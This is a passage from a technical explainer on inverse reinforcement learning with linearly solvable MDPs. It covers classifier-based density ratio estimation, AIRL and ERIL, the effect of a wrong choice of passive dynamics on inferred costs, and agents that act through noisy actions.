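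This structure reduces the number of values the classifier has to learn. On the 10-by-10 grid where the agent can stay put or move to any adjacent square, the structured classifier needs 100 values of q and 100 of v, whereas a classifier without the structure would need a separate log odds for each of the 784 possible transitions.

Uchibe averages the penalty within each dataset before adding the two averages. This gives the datasets equal weight, so the log odds need no correction for sample size. The paper still includes a correction, but it was zero in both experiments because the datasets were the same size.

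### Other ways to estimate the ratio

Logistic regression is one of several ways to estimate a density ratio, the ratio between two probability distributions. *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, a patent that goes back to a 2014 filing, lists four. Two of them, least-squares conditional density estimation (LSCDE) and Gaussian processes, estimate the controlled and passive transition probabilities separately and then divide. The other two, logistic regression and unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF), estimate the ratio directly.

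uLSIF models the ratio as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on some of the agent's data points. It chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error over the baseline distribution,

½ E_b[ (r̂ − r)² ] = ½ E_b[ r̂² ] − Eᵤ[ r̂ ] + constant

where r̂ is the estimate and r the true ratio. The true ratio is unknown, but it drops out of the middle term because averaging r̂ × r over the baseline is the same as averaging r̂ over the agent's data. Both remaining averages can be estimated from samples, and a computer finds the best weights by solving one system of linear equations. Some of the weights may come out negative, which could make the ratio negative, so uLSIF sets those to zero.

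The patent's method first estimates the ratio of state frequencies, then the ratio of pair frequencies, and finally fits q and v to the resulting log transition ratios by least squares. The fit includes a penalty that pushes many of the weights in q to exactly zero, so that the inferred cost is easier to interpret.

*Direct Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Density Ratio Estimation* (Uchibe and Doya, 2017), a later patent application, merges the last two steps by building q and v into the second ratio, as LogReg-IRL does. On a pendulum task, the two-step versions took about 2.5 minutes and the three-step versions took 4 to 9.5 minutes. The application also adds an estimator based on KL divergence, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP).

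KLIEP chooses the ratio that makes the reweighted baseline as close as possible to the agent's distribution, as measured by KL divergence. In practice it maximises the average log ratio over the agent's data. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) gives a version in which the log ratio is a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = exp( α·φ(s) ) / average of exp( α·φ ) over the baseline data

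Here φ(s) is the list of features and α their weights. The denominator makes the ratio average exactly one over the baseline data, and the problem is convex in α. OptV also maximises the log ratio of the observed transitions, but it normalises at each state separately, using the known passive probabilities.

### Atari and Reversi

Uchibe first tested LogReg-IRL on six Atari games: Boxing, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Three people supplied 1.5 million frames of play. Random play was a poor baseline because games ended too early, so Uchibe took each state the people had reached, made one random action there and recorded the next state. Both datasets then had the same starting states, so the first classifier was unnecessary. This sampling requires returning to each recorded state, which is not always possible outside a simulator.

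The true costs of the human players were unknown, so Uchibe judged the estimates by how much they helped a new player learn. A standard deep learning algorithm trained players in four ways. Each player learned from either the game's own score or the inferred cost, and its value network started from either the inferred values or zero.

In all six games, the best results came from combining the game's own score with the inferred values. Players trained on the inferred cost did worse than those trained on the score, which Uchibe attributes to the people's imperfect play. Players trained with both the inferred cost and the inferred values still scored slightly higher than the people on Enduro and Seaquest. Starting from the inferred values also sped up learning for players that used the inferred cost.

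Uchibe also tried PI_LOC, a sampling-based form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which performed extremely poorly. It needs whole trajectories, and the data contained far fewer trajectories than transitions. The usual form has to solve the forward problem at every step, which took too long on these games.

The second test used Reversi, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces. Three programs played one another. One moved at random, one used hand-set weights for the squares, and one used weights found by simulated evolution. The agent's data were 100,000 transitions from the winners' games, and the baseline was 100,000 transitions from games between two random players. The two datasets contained different positions, so this test needed both classifiers.

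| Method | Time to estimate the cost |
|---|---|
| LogReg-IRL | 4.5 hours |
| Maximum entropy with a model of the game | 38.5 hours |
| PI_LOC | 1.7 hours |

PI_LOC was fastest because it estimates neither the values nor the ratio of state frequencies. Players trained on the costs from LogReg-IRL and from model-based maximum entropy did about equally well, and those trained on PI_LOC's costs did slightly worse.

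On Reversi, the inferred cost was more useful than the game's own reward, which comes only at the end of the game. The best players used both the inferred cost and the inferred values. Players that used the game's own reward with the inferred values eventually beat every fixed opponent, but needed about 30,000 games to overtake the two weighted programs and 55,000 to overtake a program that copied the recorded moves. The inferred values helped in both tests, while the inferred cost helped on Reversi and mostly hurt on Atari.

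These results show that the estimates are useful for learning, but they are weaker evidence about what the original players wanted, because selecting the winners' games can make players seem to have preferences they lack. Suppose two players move at random and an observer keeps only the games that Black wins. The transitions in those games are the random ones, reweighted by Black's chance of winning from the next position. This is the LMDP formula, with the chance of winning as the desirability and no state cost before the end. The observer would wrongly infer that Black was steering towards good positions.

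### Comparison with OptV

The two methods fit the same identity to the agent's transitions, but they differ in what they require and in how they fail:

| | OptV | LogReg-IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Passive dynamics | Known probabilities | Samples |
| Sum over next states | At every state the agent leaves | None |
| Transition probabilities sum to one | Always | Only if the fit is good |
| State cost | Computed from v afterwards | Fitted together with v |
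| Search | Convex in v | Convex if q and v are weighted sums of features, but not with neural networks |
| Main danger | Wrong passive probabilities | Little overlap between the two datasets |

The *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation* patent calls the sum over next states the most significant problem with OptV, because in continuous problems it becomes an integral that has no exact solution. LogReg-IRL instead evaluates q and v only at states that appear in the data.

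OptV's predicted probabilities out of each state always add up to one, but LogReg-IRL avoids the sum and fits q and v separately, so its predicted probabilities, p(x'|x) exp(v(x) − q(x) − γv(x')), may add up to more or less than one. The requirement that they sum to one is the same as the Bellman equation, so if they don't, the fitted q and v do not belong to the same decision problem. An observer can check this without knowing p, because exp(v(x) − q(x) − γv(x')) should average about one over the baseline transitions that leave a given state.

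The patent also compares four ratio methods with two versions of OptV on a simulated pendulum that has to swing up and stay upright. The inventors varied the true cost, the baseline behaviour and how they chose the starting states, and gave each method 300 transitions from the agent and 300 from the baseline. All four ratio methods estimated the cost more accurately than both versions of OptV in every setting. Logistic regression did best, though not significantly better than LSCDE or uLSIF. The Gaussian-process method did worse when the baseline behaviour was a mixture of several Gaussians, which a standard Gaussian process cannot represent.

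The comparison did not test OptV under its own assumptions, because both versions had to estimate the passive dynamics p from the 300 baseline transitions, and the value function was fitted with integrals approximated by random sampling. The results suggest that when an observer has only samples, it is better to estimate the ratio directly than to estimate p and pass it to OptV. This reason to prefer a classifier does not apply to an observer who knows p and can compute the sum, since a classifier would add sampling error from the baseline.

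In the same test, every method had its lowest prediction error on held-out data at the true discount factor, 0.94. The ratios alone do not determine γ, since two different discount factors fitted the ratios in the three-state example perfectly. The true value must have given the lowest error because the chosen features and penalties favour some cost functions over others.

### When the two datasets barely overlap

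A classifier can separate the agent's data from the baseline data almost perfectly and still estimate the ratio badly. Suppose the two sets of data come from Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 6 apart. With 300 points from each, a cut halfway between the means puts fewer than one point on the wrong side on average. The true log ratio rises by 6 for each unit of distance, but a classifier whose log odds rose by 20 would separate the points almost as well. If no points are on the wrong side, the training loss keeps falling as the slope of the log odds increases, so logistic regression would increase the slope without limit.

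Researchers call this the density chasm. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) explains that samples are scarce in the low-density region between the two distributions, where the classifier would have to learn how steep the ratio is. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) finds that the estimated ratio can also be far below its true value where the denominator is close to zero, even for one-dimensional Gaussians.

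A least-squares estimator still returns an answer in these conditions. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of the problem across the sciences, warns that this answer is an extrapolation rather than an estimate, because nothing constrains the model outside the region with data. A classifier can correctly identify which source is more likely and still get the odds wrong. The survey adds that a classifier's score can be trusted as a ratio only after separate checks of its calibration.

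In an LMDP, the controlled and passive data usually differ more in which states they cover than in the transitions from each state. In the earlier example of a particle moving towards a goal, control shifts the particle by 0.01 in a time step of 0.01, while noise moves it by about 0.1, so the controlled and passive distributions of the next position overlap almost completely. But over a long run the agent may reach places where an uncontrolled particle almost never goes. The observer has no passive transitions there, so the estimates of q and v depend on how the networks extrapolate.

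Uchibe's procedure for Atari avoids this problem by starting both datasets from the same states. It also limits the size of the transition ratio. If the baseline chooses each of k actions with probability 1/k, no next state can be more than k times as likely under the agent as under the baseline. With six actions, the log ratio can't exceed 1.79.

When an observer cannot choose the starting states, a common remedy is to add intermediate distributions between the two being compared. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) traces this approach to telescoping ratio estimation, which Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann introduced in 2020. In the Gaussian example, the analyst could add five intermediate distributions, one unit apart, and train a classifier on each of the six neighbouring pairs. Each pair overlaps well, and the six log ratios add up to the log ratio of the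 original two distributions.

Later methods replace the separate steps with a continuous path, along which the log ratio is an integral. Computing the integral usually takes many small numerical steps for each evaluation. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates it in one step. All these methods make better use of weak overlap, but they can't supply information about transitions that the passive dynamics never produce.

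Another remedy is to replace the baseline in the denominator with an equal mixture of both distributions. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* recommends this relative ratio, which cannot exceed 2, for judging generative models. It does not help much with inferring costs, because an observer still has to convert it to the ordinary log ratio. For datasets of equal size, the relative ratio is twice the classifier's probability D, and when D is near 1, a tiny error in D becomes a large error in the log ratio. For example, log ratios of 5 and 7 correspond to D values of 0.993 and 0.999.

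*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends plotting a histogram of the estimated log ratios for each dataset. If the two histograms do not overlap, the datasets themselves probably overlap too little for the estimates to be reliable.

### Using the learner's own behaviour as the baseline

Uchibe considers the dependence on the baseline dataset a major limitation of LogReg-IRL, and suggests generating the baseline with a learner that is itself trained on the inferred cost. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, works in a similar way. It repeats three steps:

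1. A learner acts in the environment and records its transitions.
2. A classifier learns to separate the expert's transitions from the learner's, and this gives an estimate of the cost. The expert is the agent whose behaviour the observer wants to explain.
3. The learner improves its behaviour under the estimated cost.

The method borrows this contest from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. As the learner comes to resemble the expert, the two datasets overlap more and the density chasm narrows. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a classifier to separate an expert's states from those of the current policy.

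AIRL's classifier has nearly the same structure as LogReg-IRL's. In costs, its log odds are

v(x) − c(x) − γv(x') − log π(a|x)

where c(x) is a state cost and π(a|x) is the known probability that the learner takes action a. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* derives this form from the ratio between the probabilities of whole trajectories. The environment's own transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so AIRL needs no model of the environment.

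The learner's behaviour supplies the baseline data but does not serve as the passive dynamics in the cost, because subtracting log π(a|x) removes the learner from the comparison. The first three terms therefore estimate the log of the expert's action probability. If the outcome of each action is deterministic, c is then the cost from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and the conversion given earlier turns it into the LMDP's state cost.

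The subtracted term is essential once the learner's behaviour matches the expert's, because no classifier can then separate the two datasets and the log odds are zero everywhere. An unstructured classifier would then contain no information about costs. In AIRL, the first three terms must still add up to log π(a|x), so the observer can recover the cost if the conditions for identification hold.

### ERIL

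Uchibe and Doya (2020), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, combined the two approaches in a method called entropy-regularised imitation learning (ERIL). The expert in their model earns a bonus for random behaviour and pays a KL cost for departing from the learner's current policy. The log odds of ERIL's second classifier are

s(x) + β[ v(x) − c(x) − γv(x') ] − w log π(a|x)

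where s(x) again comes from a first classifier that compares states. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the relative sizes of the bonus and the KL cost. LogReg-IRL and AIRL are special cases:

| Method | State classifier s(x) | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| LogReg-IRL | Estimated | 0 |
| AIRL | Set to zero | 1 |
| ERIL | Estimated | Chosen by the analyst |

In experiments on simulated bodies, Uchibe and Doya used settings that correspond to w = 0.91, so ERIL was much closer to AIRL than to an LMDP. If the expert's actions are unobserved, one can set w to zero, as they did in a study of people balancing a pole.

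Setting w to zero is a problem if the baseline comes only from the learner's latest behaviour. Once the learner matches the expert, the log transition ratio is zero everywhere, which a constant cost would explain. ERIL keeps the learner's transitions from all earlier rounds, so the baseline does not become identical to the expert's data. But the baseline is then a mixture of many policies, and the inferred cost depends on how the learner happened to improve. In theory the method should also reweight these older transitions, but Uchibe and Doya leave this out because earlier work found it made little difference.

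ERIL's two halves also share the value function v. The classifier updates v while estimating the cost, and the learner updates it while improving its behaviour. This extends the finding from Atari and Reversi that inferred value functions help later learning.

Uchibe and Doya tested ERIL on six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including a simulated ant and a humanoid. The experts were policies that another algorithm had trained on the true reward. On every task, ERIL needed fewer interactions with the simulator than the five other imitation methods, and it was consistently among the best when there were few demonstrations. With 25 demonstrations, copying the expert's actions also came close to the expert's performance.

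They then removed parts of ERIL one at a time on the ant task. A second classifier with no built-in structure learned most slowly at first. Training the learner on the inferred cost without sharing v also slowed learning, unless the learner received v as a shaping term. Removing the first classifier made no significant difference, perhaps because the expert and the learner started in similar states and visited similar ones.

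An experiment with a real robot arm tested that explanation. The arm had to reach a target while avoiding coloured blocks, using camera images and its joint angles. Motion-planning software demonstrated the task from three starting poses, and the learner practised from five. ERIL achieved the best final performance, but without the first classifier it did no better than AIRL. The ratio of state frequencies therefore seems to matter when the learner starts in places where the expert has not been.

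All these tests measured how well the learner imitated the expert, not whether the inferred cost was the expert's own, which is harder to determine.

Using the learner as the baseline also gives up one of the main advantages of the LMDP approach, which is that OptV and LogReg-IRL never solve the forward problem. AIRL and ERIL keep improving a learner throughout and need an environment or simulator for it to act in. ERIL also assumes that the same action has the same effects for the expert and the learner. Uchibe and Doya point out that a humanoid robot could not learn from a person with ERIL unless the person guided the robot's body by hand. They propose adding a third classifier to estimate the ratio between the two bodies' dynamics.

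## Where the passive dynamics come from and what a wrong choice does

An observer can record what an agent does, but often not what it would have done without control. The passive dynamics p must then come from another source, such as a physical model or an assumption. An agent for which every state costs zero would follow p, so the choice of p affects every cost inferred from the same behaviour.

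### Sources of passive dynamics

| Source of p | What an agent with no state costs would do |
|---|---|
| Physics without motor input | Go limp |
| Random walk on the allowed moves | Pick an exit at random |
| Random actions | Press buttons at random |
| Average behaviour of a population | Do what most people do |
| An earlier policy | Carry on as before |

For a mechanical system, p comes from the equations of motion. In Dvijotham and Todorov's continuous problems, the drift includes gravity, springs and dampers, and the noise comes from random forces. With these passive dynamics, a person standing still is using a lot of control, because they would fall over without muscle activity, and the costs inferred from their behavior would include a cost for lying on the floor.

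Animals are harder to model this way. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how the worm *C. elegans* moves on a plate that is warmer at one end. They defined the state as the temperature and its rate of change, and assumed that an uncontrolled worm keeps crawling in roughly the same direction, so under p the temperature keeps changing at its current rate, apart from Gaussian noise. They compare this persistence to inertia, but a worm with no motor activity would not crawl at all. Because p already includes crawling, the inferred costs can help explain why a worm turns but not why it moves.

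For discrete problems, Todorov usually takes the passive dynamics p to be a random walk. The inferred costs then depend on how the analyst divides the map into states. Suppose drivers at a junction go to a park half the time and to a car park half the time. If the car park is one state, they appear indifferent between the two. If its two entrances are separate states, a random walk would go to the car park two times in three, so the same drivers appear to prefer the park, with a cost-to-go that is lower by ln 2.

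Uchibe constructs the passive dynamics p by averaging the transition probabilities of all the actions with equal weight, so p depends on which actions are listed. If three of the six buttons on a game controller do nothing, a player who presses buttons at random stands still at least half the time, and a player who stands still less often than the random player appears to dislike standing still.

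An analyst who wants to know what one driver likes could estimate p from the movements of all drivers. Any taste they share then becomes part of p. If everyone avoids a road full of potholes, a driver who avoids it as much as the others do appears not to mind potholes. Also, even if each driver is an optimal LMDP agent, the average of their transition probabilities usually isn't optimal for any state cost, so the comparison with one driver may not fit the model exactly.

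Using an earlier policy as p has a more precise meaning. Suppose an agent's state cost changes from q₀ to q₁, its cost-to-go changes from v₀ to v₁, and its optimal transitions change from u₀ to u₁. Subtracting the identity for the log transition ratio before the change from the one after it gives

log [ u₁(x'|x) / u₀(x'|x) ] = [v₁(x) − v₀(x)] − [q₁(x) − q₀(x)] − [v₁(x') − v₀(x')]

The underlying passive probabilities cancel, leaving an identity of the same form as the original. An observer who treats the earlier behaviour as passive therefore recovers the change in cost, q₁ − q₀, provided the passive dynamics and the KL weight are the same on both occasions. For example, a neuroscientist could record a rat in a maze before and after placing food there, and infer how the food changed the rat's costs without knowing how an uncontrolled rat would move.

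### A wrong baseline in the three-state example

In the three-state example, the passive probabilities out of A are 1/2 for staying and 1/2 for moving to B. Suppose an observer wrongly believes they are 1/4 and 3/4, perhaps because the floor seems to slope towards B. The observer knows the correct passive probabilities out of B and that the goal costs nothing.

The agent leaves A with probability 3/4, as this observer expects of an uncontrolled agent. Both log ratios at A are therefore zero, which implies that A has zero cost and that A and B have the same cost-to-go. The log ratios at B are still −1.792 and 0.606, so v(A) is still ln 11. The cost of B is then ln 11 − 0.606, or ln 6.

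| | Correct p | Wrong p |
|---|---|---|
| v(A) | ln 11 = 2.40 | ln 11 = 2.40 |
| v(B) | ln(11/3) = 1.30 | ln 11 = 2.40 |
| q(A) | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0 |
| q(B) | ln 2 = 0.69 | ln 6 = 1.79 |

The wrong model reproduces all four transition probabilities exactly, so more data from the same environment would not reveal the error. The wrong model would also predict the effects of some changes correctly. For example, if the passive dynamics at B led to the goal only one time in ten, both models would give v(A) = 3.93 and the same behaviour.

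Other changes would separate them. Suppose the experimenter makes it possible to stay at B, so that the passive dynamics there lead to A, B and the goal with probability 1/3 each. The agent would stay at B one time in six. The observer with the wrong p would predict one time in eighteen, because their model makes B seem much worse than it is.

### How an error in p passes into the costs

Let p̂ be the observer's version of the passive dynamics, and let e(x,x') = log p̂(x'|x) − log p(x'|x) be its error. The observer calculates R(x,x') − e(x,x') instead of the true log ratio R(x,x'). Suppose the error splits into a part for the current state and a part for the next, e(x,x') = a(x) + b(x'). Then

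R(x,x') − e(x,x') = v(x) − q(x) − v(x') − a(x) − b(x')

This has the form of an ordinary log transition ratio, with estimates

v̂(x) = v(x) + b(x)

q̂(x) = q(x) + a(x) + b(x)

up to the usual constants. An observer who overstates the passive probability of moving to a state will therefore overestimate its cost-to-go, because the agent goes there less often than the observer expects.

The two parts of the error are not independent. Both sets of passive probabilities must sum to one, so

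a(x) = −log Σ p(x'|x) exp(b(x'))

The error in q(x) is thus b(x) minus a kind of average of b over the next states. If b changes only gradually across the map, q̂ may be nearly right even when v̂ is far from v. In the three-state example, b changes abruptly, from ln 3 at B to zero at A and G. The value of a is −ln 2 at A and zero at B. The formulas give errors of −ln 2 in q(A) and ln 3 in q(B), as in the table.

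Discounting divides b(x) by γ in both formulas. If the KL weight is not 1, the observer estimates βv and βq, with errors as large as before. A wrong p therefore does relatively little harm when β is large, because the agent's own effect on the log ratios is then large.

If the error doesn't split, v and q cannot absorb all of it. When the error is small, OptV absorbs the splittable part that best fits the error by least squares, with more weight on transitions the agent makes often. The rest appears as a mismatch between predicted and observed transitions.

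For continuous motion, an error in p is usually an error in the drift. Take the particle that moves towards its goal at speed 1, in still air, with a state cost of 1/2 per unit of time. If the observer believes that a wind of speed w is blowing towards the goal, the estimated cost-to-go rises by 1 − w per unit of distance, and the estimated state cost is (1 − w²)/2. The results for a few beliefs are:

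| Wind the observer assumes | Slope of v̂ | State cost q̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 away from the goal | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| None (correct) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 towards the goal | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 towards the goal | 0 | 0 |
| 2 towards the goal | −1 | −1.5 |

Two observers who assume equally strong winds in opposite directions would infer the same incorrect state cost. In the last row, the particle moves more slowly than the assumed wind would carry it, so being away from the goal appears to be rewarded.

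In one dimension, some function v̂ can compensate for any error in the drift. In two dimensions, it can compensate for a constant error but not for one that circulates around a point, because a function cannot slope downhill all the way round a circle. The size of the noise is easier to get right because, in a diffusion, control leaves it unchanged over short intervals, so the observer can estimate it from the agent's controlled movements.

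### When p is unknown

Dvijotham and Todorov suggest that future work could use the log p term that OptV drops to learn p as well, "under some regularizing assumptions". Kohjima, Matsubayashi and Sawada (2017) took up this problem in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP*. They wanted to infer a person's interest in different parts of a city from past movements alone. The right p would describe the movements of someone equally interested in every place, but no such person can be observed.

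Behaviour alone cannot determine both the passive dynamics p and the state cost. An agent with zero cost in every state follows its passive dynamics exactly. So for any LMDP, a second LMDP with zero cost in every state and p equal to the first agent's optimal transitions produces the same behaviour. In the error formulas, this is the case b = −v, where the error in p cancels the whole cost-to-go.

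In a toy example, Kohjima and colleagues show that dividing the passive odds of staying in a state by K and lowering that state's cost-to-go by log(K)/γ leaves the optimal probabilities unchanged. The same behavior can therefore mean that the agent likes the state more or that it was more likely to end up there anyway, and varying K shifts gradually between these explanations.

Zero is not the only cost that fits. In the discounted problems that they study, an analyst can choose any state cost q̂ and find a p̂ that makes it consistent with the observed transitions u. The first step is to solve

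v̂(x) = q̂(x) + log Σ u(x'|x) exp(γv̂(x'))

which has exactly one solution when γ is below 1 and the number of states is finite. The second is to multiply each u(x'|x) by exp(γv̂(x')) and rescale the products to sum to one. Reweighting the resulting p̂ by exp(−γv̂) gives back u. So without some knowledge of p, the behaviour excludes no state cost at all.

Dvijotham and Todorov's uniqueness result assumes that the observer knows p. If the observer doesn't, the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found in ordinary decision problems returns.

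### Several agents with the same passive dynamics

Kohjima and colleagues' remedy is to observe several agents that share p and the discount factor but have different state costs, and to add prior distributions for the unknown quantities.

The first part determines how the agents' costs differ. Subtracting the identity for one agent from the identity for the other removes p, as in the comparison of a rat before and after food arrived. If the states are linked as described earlier, the data determine the difference between the two agents' costs up to a constant.

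Data from any number of agents cannot determine the part of their costs that they all share. For any function b, the analyst can multiply the passive probabilities by exp(b(x')), rescale them, and add b/γ to every agent's cost-to-go, and the model will predict the same behaviour. This changes each agent's costs but not the differences between agents' costs. If every driver in the data likes the waterfront, their movements cannot show how much of the traffic there is due to its appeal and how much to the layout of the streets.

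The priors determine this common part. One is a Gaussian that pulls every cost-to-go towards zero. Another does the same for every −log p, which in effect pulls the passive probabilities out of each state towards equality. The algorithm estimates the strength of both pulls from the data, alternating between updates to the costs-to-go, the passive probabilities and these strengths. It uses an approximation called variational Bayes. The Gaussian prior on −log p does not make the estimated passive probabilities sum to one, so an analyst should rescale them before computing state costs.

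More data of the same kind would not reduce the priors' influence on the common part. An agent whose cost is already known would help more. Applying the procedure above to that agent's cost and transitions gives a single p̂, which the analyst can then use for all the other agents.

### Tests on a grid and in Yokohama

Kohjima and colleagues first simulated four agents on a grid with obstacles. Each agent had its own goal, and its state cost was 0 at that goal and 1 everywhere else. The passive dynamics were a uniform random walk. The estimated values and passive probabilities got closer to the true ones as the number of observed transitions per state for each agent rose from 5 to 10 and then 20. The algorithm's objective settled within about 50 rounds, but the strengths of the priors took more than 200 rounds to settle.

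The method predicted new transitions from the grid better than a version that kept p fixed at random starting values. This is a weak comparison because those values were wrong. The prior also made p easier to recover, since it favours uniform passive dynamics and the true ones were uniform.

The second test used GPS records, supplied by NAVITIME JAPAN, from drivers in Yokohama's Minato Mirai 21 district who had a navigation app on their phones. Kohjima and colleagues reduced the streets to a network of landmarks, trained on five holidays between 13 April and 1 May 2015, and tested on 2 May. They treated three periods of the day (10:00 to 12:59, 14:00 to 16:59 and 17:00 to 19:59) as three agents with the same p.

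OptV with a uniform p predicted the test data about as well as the paper's method did with a random, fixed p. When the paper's method learned p, it predicted the data better than both. It also assigned lower costs-to-go to places near attractions, which is plausible, although nobody knows the drivers' true costs.

The better predictions show either that a uniform random walk is a poor model of uncontrolled driving in this district, or that drivers have habits that a flexible p can represent but a state cost cannot. Every pair of p and costs that produces the same transitions predicts equally well, so the predictions can't show whether the method separated the two correctly. Treating times of day as agents also requires the passive dynamics to stay the same from morning to evening. If evening congestion diverts traffic from a street, the method may attribute the drop in traffic to drivers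 disliking that street in the evening.

### Changing the reference policy

Uchibe writes that the costs and values from LogReg-IRL "severely depend on the choice of the baseline dataset". He used only one kind of baseline for the Atari games and one for Reversi, so his experiments do not show how severe the dependence is.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, compare two baselines directly. Their agent pays a KL cost for departing from a reference policy μ(a|x), which gives probabilities of actions rather than next states. If Q(x,a) is the expected total cost of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards, the expert's policy π satisfies

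log [ π(a|x) / μ(a|x) ] = β[ v(x) − Q(x,a) ]

The method first trains a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into actions like the expert's. This model gives the slope of log π with respect to the action. Subtracting the slope of log μ leaves the slope of Q, and two further stages estimate the missing offset for each state and then the cost. The method never has to train a new policy to improve its cost estimate.

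With a uniform μ there is nothing to subtract. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used a Gaussian μ from a neural network that they fixed in advance and did not fit to the demonstrations. They tested both on three simulated bodies and report the average score per episode, with standard deviations:

| Task | Uniform μ | Gaussian μ | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 285 ± 28 | 208 ± 7 | 316 ± 1 |
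| Walker2d | 4,933 ± 53 | 4,722 ± 230 | 5,861 ± 74 |
| Hopper | 3,414 ± 210 | 3,868 ± 80 | 4,098 ± 248 |

Changing the reference lowered the Swimmer score from 90% of the expert's to 66% and raised the Hopper score from 83% to 94%. It lowered the Walker2d score from 84% to 81%, a drop slightly smaller than the standard deviation of the scores with the Gaussian μ.

The experts came from soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that gives a bonus for random behaviour. This bonus is equivalent to a KL cost with a uniform reference, so the uniform μ was close to correct, but it did worse on Hopper. A high score therefore doesn't show that the analyst has chosen the right reference. Chen and colleagues say that demonstrations cannot separate an unknown reference from the reward without further assumptions.

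A wrong μ is also harder to detect in their model than in an LMDP, because their cost may depend on the action. If the analyst uses μ̂ instead of μ, the inferred cost of each action rises by log(μ̂/μ)/β and the model fits just as well as it would with μ. In an LMDP, the state cost can absorb an error only if the log ratio of the assumed to the true passive dynamics is the sum of a term that depends on the current state and a term that depends on the next state.

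### Checking the baseline

An analyst who is unsure of p can repeat the inference with several plausible versions. In the three-state example, suppose the uncertainty concerns only s, the passive probability of staying at A. The inferred costs are ln(4s) for A and ln(2(1 − s)/s) for B:

| Passive probability of staying at A | q(A) | q(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.79 |
| 0.40 | 0.47 | 1.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
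| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

The analyst can't tell which state is worse without knowing whether s is above or below one half. But v(A) is ln 11 in every row, so the analyst can rely on that value without knowing s. If state costs cannot be negative, s must lie between 1/4 and 2/3, so q(A) is at most 0.98.

The earlier test would miss every wrong value in this table. It checks whether the log ratios split into one term for each state, so it detects only errors that do not split that way.

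Data recorded without control are more informative. An engineer can switch off a robot's motors, record how it moves, and run the inverse method on the recording with the assumed p. If p is right, the inferred costs will be zero apart from sampling error. If p is wrong by an error that splits, the inferred costs will equal the errors a(x) + b(x). The engineer can then subtract them from the costs inferred for the controlled robot. In the three-state example, an uncontrolled agent would appear to have costs of −ln 2 at A and ln 3 at B. Subtracting these from the wrong estimates, 0 and ln 6, gives ln 2 for both states.

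Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a related check with surrogate data representing worms that wandered with no strategy. They found that the strategies inferred from real worms were unlikely to arise by chance. This helps rule out patterns caused by noise, but it can reveal a wrong p only if the surrogate worms move as real ones would without control.

Animals rarely provide uncontrolled data. A rat in an empty maze may be exploring or looking for a way out, so its movements may already reflect costs. An experimenter can still treat those movements as the product of an earlier policy if the results are reported as changes in cost.

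## Agents that act through noisy actions

Even an observer who knows the passive dynamics can misread an agent that doesn't set its transition probabilities directly. A sailor chooses a heading, but the wind also affects where the boat ends up. Most agents likewise choose actions whose outcomes include noise they cannot remove. An observer who assumes an LMDP will wrongly infer that the agent has no preference among outcomes it can't control.

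### A fork with unreliable actions

Take again the agent that can try to go left or right and succeeds nine times in ten. At this fork, a failed attempt ends on the other side. An agent that exerts no control picks an action at random, so the passive probability of each side is 1/2. The agent pays a KL cost for departing from this random choice of actions, and its best policy is

π(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) exp( −E[v(x')|x,a] )

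where π₀ is the random baseline policy. This is the LMDP formula with actions in place of next states, and with the expected cost-to-go after each action in place of the cost-to-go itself.

Suppose the cost-to-go is 2 lower on the left than on the right. Trying to go left gives an expected cost-to-go that is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 lower than trying to go right, so the agent tries left with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.6) = 0.832. It arrives on the left with probability 0.9 × 0.832 + 0.1 × 0.168 = 0.766. An observer who records only the arrivals finds that the log transition ratios for left and right differ by 1.18. In an LMDP this difference would equal the gap in cost-to-go, so the observer infers a gap of 1.18 instead of 2.

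| True gap | Probability of trying left | Probability of arriving left | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.652 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.832 | 0.766 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.982 | 0.886 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 0.8997 | 2.19 |

The apparent gap can never exceed ln 9, or about 2.20, because even an agent that always tries to go left ends up on the right one time in ten. Small gaps shrink to about 64% of their true size. The noise multiplies them by 0.8 when the agent decides, since neither action is certain to reach its target, and by 0.8 again when the agent acts on that decision.

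The observer also underestimates the control cost. With a true gap of 2, the KL divergence between the agent's policy and random choice is 0.24, but the divergence between the resulting distributions of arrivals is 0.15.

The earlier test, which checks whether the agent's preference between two next states depends on its current state, misses this error if the noise is the same everywhere, because the noise then shrinks the apparent gap by the same amount at every fork leading to the same two states. If attempts at another fork succeed only seven times in ten, a gap of 2 appears as 0.31 at that fork and 1.18 at the original one, so the test detects the error.

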